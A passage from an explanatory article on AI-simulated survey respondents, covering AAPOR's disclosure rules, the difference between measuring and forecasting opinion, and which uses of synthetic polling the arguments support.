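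NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, similarly defends human data as the basis of trustworthy research in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. NORC is nevertheless studying how to integrate synthetic respondents with randomly recruited human panels, the subject of an August conference talk co-authored by NORC's Leah Christian and listed by the American Statistical Association (2026). The research company Verian objects more firmly to replacing people in social research, particularly when the results inform public policy.

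AAPOR's amended code requires members to address some of these concerns. When they release results to the public or to a client, they must explain how they generated any AI responses, publish the instructions given to chatbots, state how many responses came from humans, and describe how researchers checked the AI's output. If a sample mixes people and simulated respondents, members must make that clear to readers.

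The rule on weights is the same as for human surveys. Researchers must describe each adjustment, name the variables and give the source of the population totals, or state that they did not weight the data. For simulated surveys, "not weighted" is ambiguous. A researcher who matched the population before collecting any answers, by drawing personas in proportion to the census, could truthfully report it, and so could one who invented 1,000 personas. The reader can tell them apart only from the description of how the researcher generated the responses.

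AAPOR's code is also less specific about models than about weights. If AI sorts people's answers into categories, the code requires researchers to name the software or platform. For simulated answers, it requires them only to explain how the answers were generated, so it is unclear whether they must name the model and its version. That matters because a change of model can change the result even if the prompt and weights stay the same.

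Even if researchers fully disclosed the weights, readers could not tell from them whether the answers are right. The code requires researchers to describe any validation but sets no minimum level of accuracy.

### Measurement or forecast

Recht distinguishes measurement from forecasting, which helps clarify what weighting can achieve. A measurement quantifies something that exists now, such as the share of likely voters who would choose a candidate today. A forecast predicts a future outcome, such as the number of ballots the candidate will receive. Recht considers the ballots much more real than the share, a vague psychological total that depends on how pollsters define and ask about it.

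Forecasting doesn't require talking to people, and some experts predict elections from economic growth and the president's approval rating. Recht calls language models excellent at prediction and mentions research by Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the results of randomised trials surprisingly well. In Recht's view, researchers disagree mainly about what the models' answers measure.

A poll can detect a change in public opinion when nothing else has changed, but a simulated survey cannot. Suppose a scandal breaks on Tuesday and lowers a candidate's support by 10 points in every demographic group. A poll on Wednesday would show a drop of about 10 points. A simulated survey with the same model, personas and prompt would still give Monday's result, apart from random variation. No demographic weights could correct this error, because the number of people in each group is the same. If the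 researcher added news of the scandal to the prompt, the model would predict people's reaction, perhaps correctly, but the survey would still not measure it.

A weighted simulation combines measured group sizes with predicted opinions. Weighting can improve the forecast if the predictions are good, but it doesn't turn them into measurements of anyone's opinion. Prediction-powered inference does use measured opinions, because it corrects the model's predictions with answers from a human sample. If the people in that sample became 10 points less favourable and the model's predictions stayed the same, the corrected estimate would fall by 10 points, however much weight the method gave the model.

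Human polls pass only in part, because so few people respond. If the scandal changed the minds only of people who never answer polls, the poll would miss the change too, so polls and simulations differ here in degree.

The distinction also affects how researchers can tell whether to trust a simulation. They can eventually compare an election forecast with the votes, as when Verasight's simulated voters missed the 2026 Senate margins by more than the polling averages did. Support for a proposed pension rule is never counted unless there is a referendum, so the main way to check a simulated figure is to carry out the survey it was supposed to replace.

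### Which uses the arguments support

Supporters say the main benefits of simulated respondents are testing questions, reaching groups too small or costly to survey, and speed. Testing questions requires the least accuracy. Having a model complete a questionnaire hundreds of times can reveal that one answer leads to the wrong page, even if all the model's opinions are wrong. The answers don't need weighting, because nobody will report them as public opinion.

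Testing whether people will understand a question is harder. Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues at NORC (2024) studied whether language models could speed up the design of open-ended questions. Their main conclusion is the paper's title, *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents*. A model that knows far more than most people may also understand a question that would confuse them. Simulated pretests can replace some of the work of checking a questionnaire, but they are a poor substitute for trying it on people.

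Cost is a weaker reason to use simulations than it first appears. Rothschild and colleagues note that online panels of people are still fairly cheap. They also expect simulations to be least accurate for the groups that cost most to reach, which is where simulation would save the most money. Shor and colleagues' poor results for rare combinations of traits support this expectation. Gallup nevertheless lists hard-to-reach populations among the possible uses of its agents.

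Simulated answers can make estimates from a small human sample slightly more precise. In a study of diet, the gain in precision was about 15% for a sample of 100 people, according to slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A more modest use would be to help researchers choose which groups to interview more. A bad choice would waste some money, but the published figures would still come from people.

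The speed of simulated respondents is most tempting just after an event, when a model has the least to go on. In *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), Porter, a contributor to the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, imagines a campaign manager who asks an AI model the morning after a debate what undecided voters now think. Porter writes that the answer may be right, but no voter gave it. Novelli and colleagues warn that simulations calibrated to past elections often become unreliable after a scandal or a change of leader. Speed is more useful for comparing 50 wordings of a message on a familiar subject, provided the party accepts that it may discard some good ones.

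Berger and colleagues describe another kind of fast polling, in which AI summarises opinions people have expressed across the web. Like Twitter-based polls, this could detect a reaction to last night's debate, but only among people who post.

A poll of 1,000 people leaves out nearly everyone, so the objection that nobody asked the people being represented needs to be more precise. In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and those selected can speak for themselves. A simulation built from census profiles gives nobody that chance. Gallup's agents fall in between. The people they are based on agreed to an interview, but they never heard the new question and can't correct the answer given in their name.

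Part of the objection is about accuracy. In *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), Pew's Courtney Kennedy warns that assuming AI knows the answer risks "misunderstanding what's actually happening in the public". A sufficiently good simulation would remove that risk, but it would not address Verian's concern about legitimacy, which applies whenever the result is supposed to give people a say. A government that simulated a public consultation would not have consulted anyone, even if it weighted the personas to the census and predicted every response correctly.

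This part of the objection doesn't apply to every government use. A transport agency that wants to know how many passengers will avoid a closed line needs an accurate number, and it can get one from a simulation without anyone's permission. If the agency then has to choose which line to close, and the law or good practice entitles passengers to be heard, the same simulation can inform the plan but can't replace hearing them.

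Campaigns' use of simulated focus groups is harder to judge. A party can choose its slogans by any method, so simulating a focus group takes no formal right away from voters. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas of a less direct harm. If leaders use AI to learn what the public thinks and then repeat what it tells them to the public, the artificial picture may start to shape real opinion. AAPOR's disclosure rules would do little to prevent this, because they apply when researchers release results to the public or a client, and a party that runs its own simulations doesn't have to release anything.
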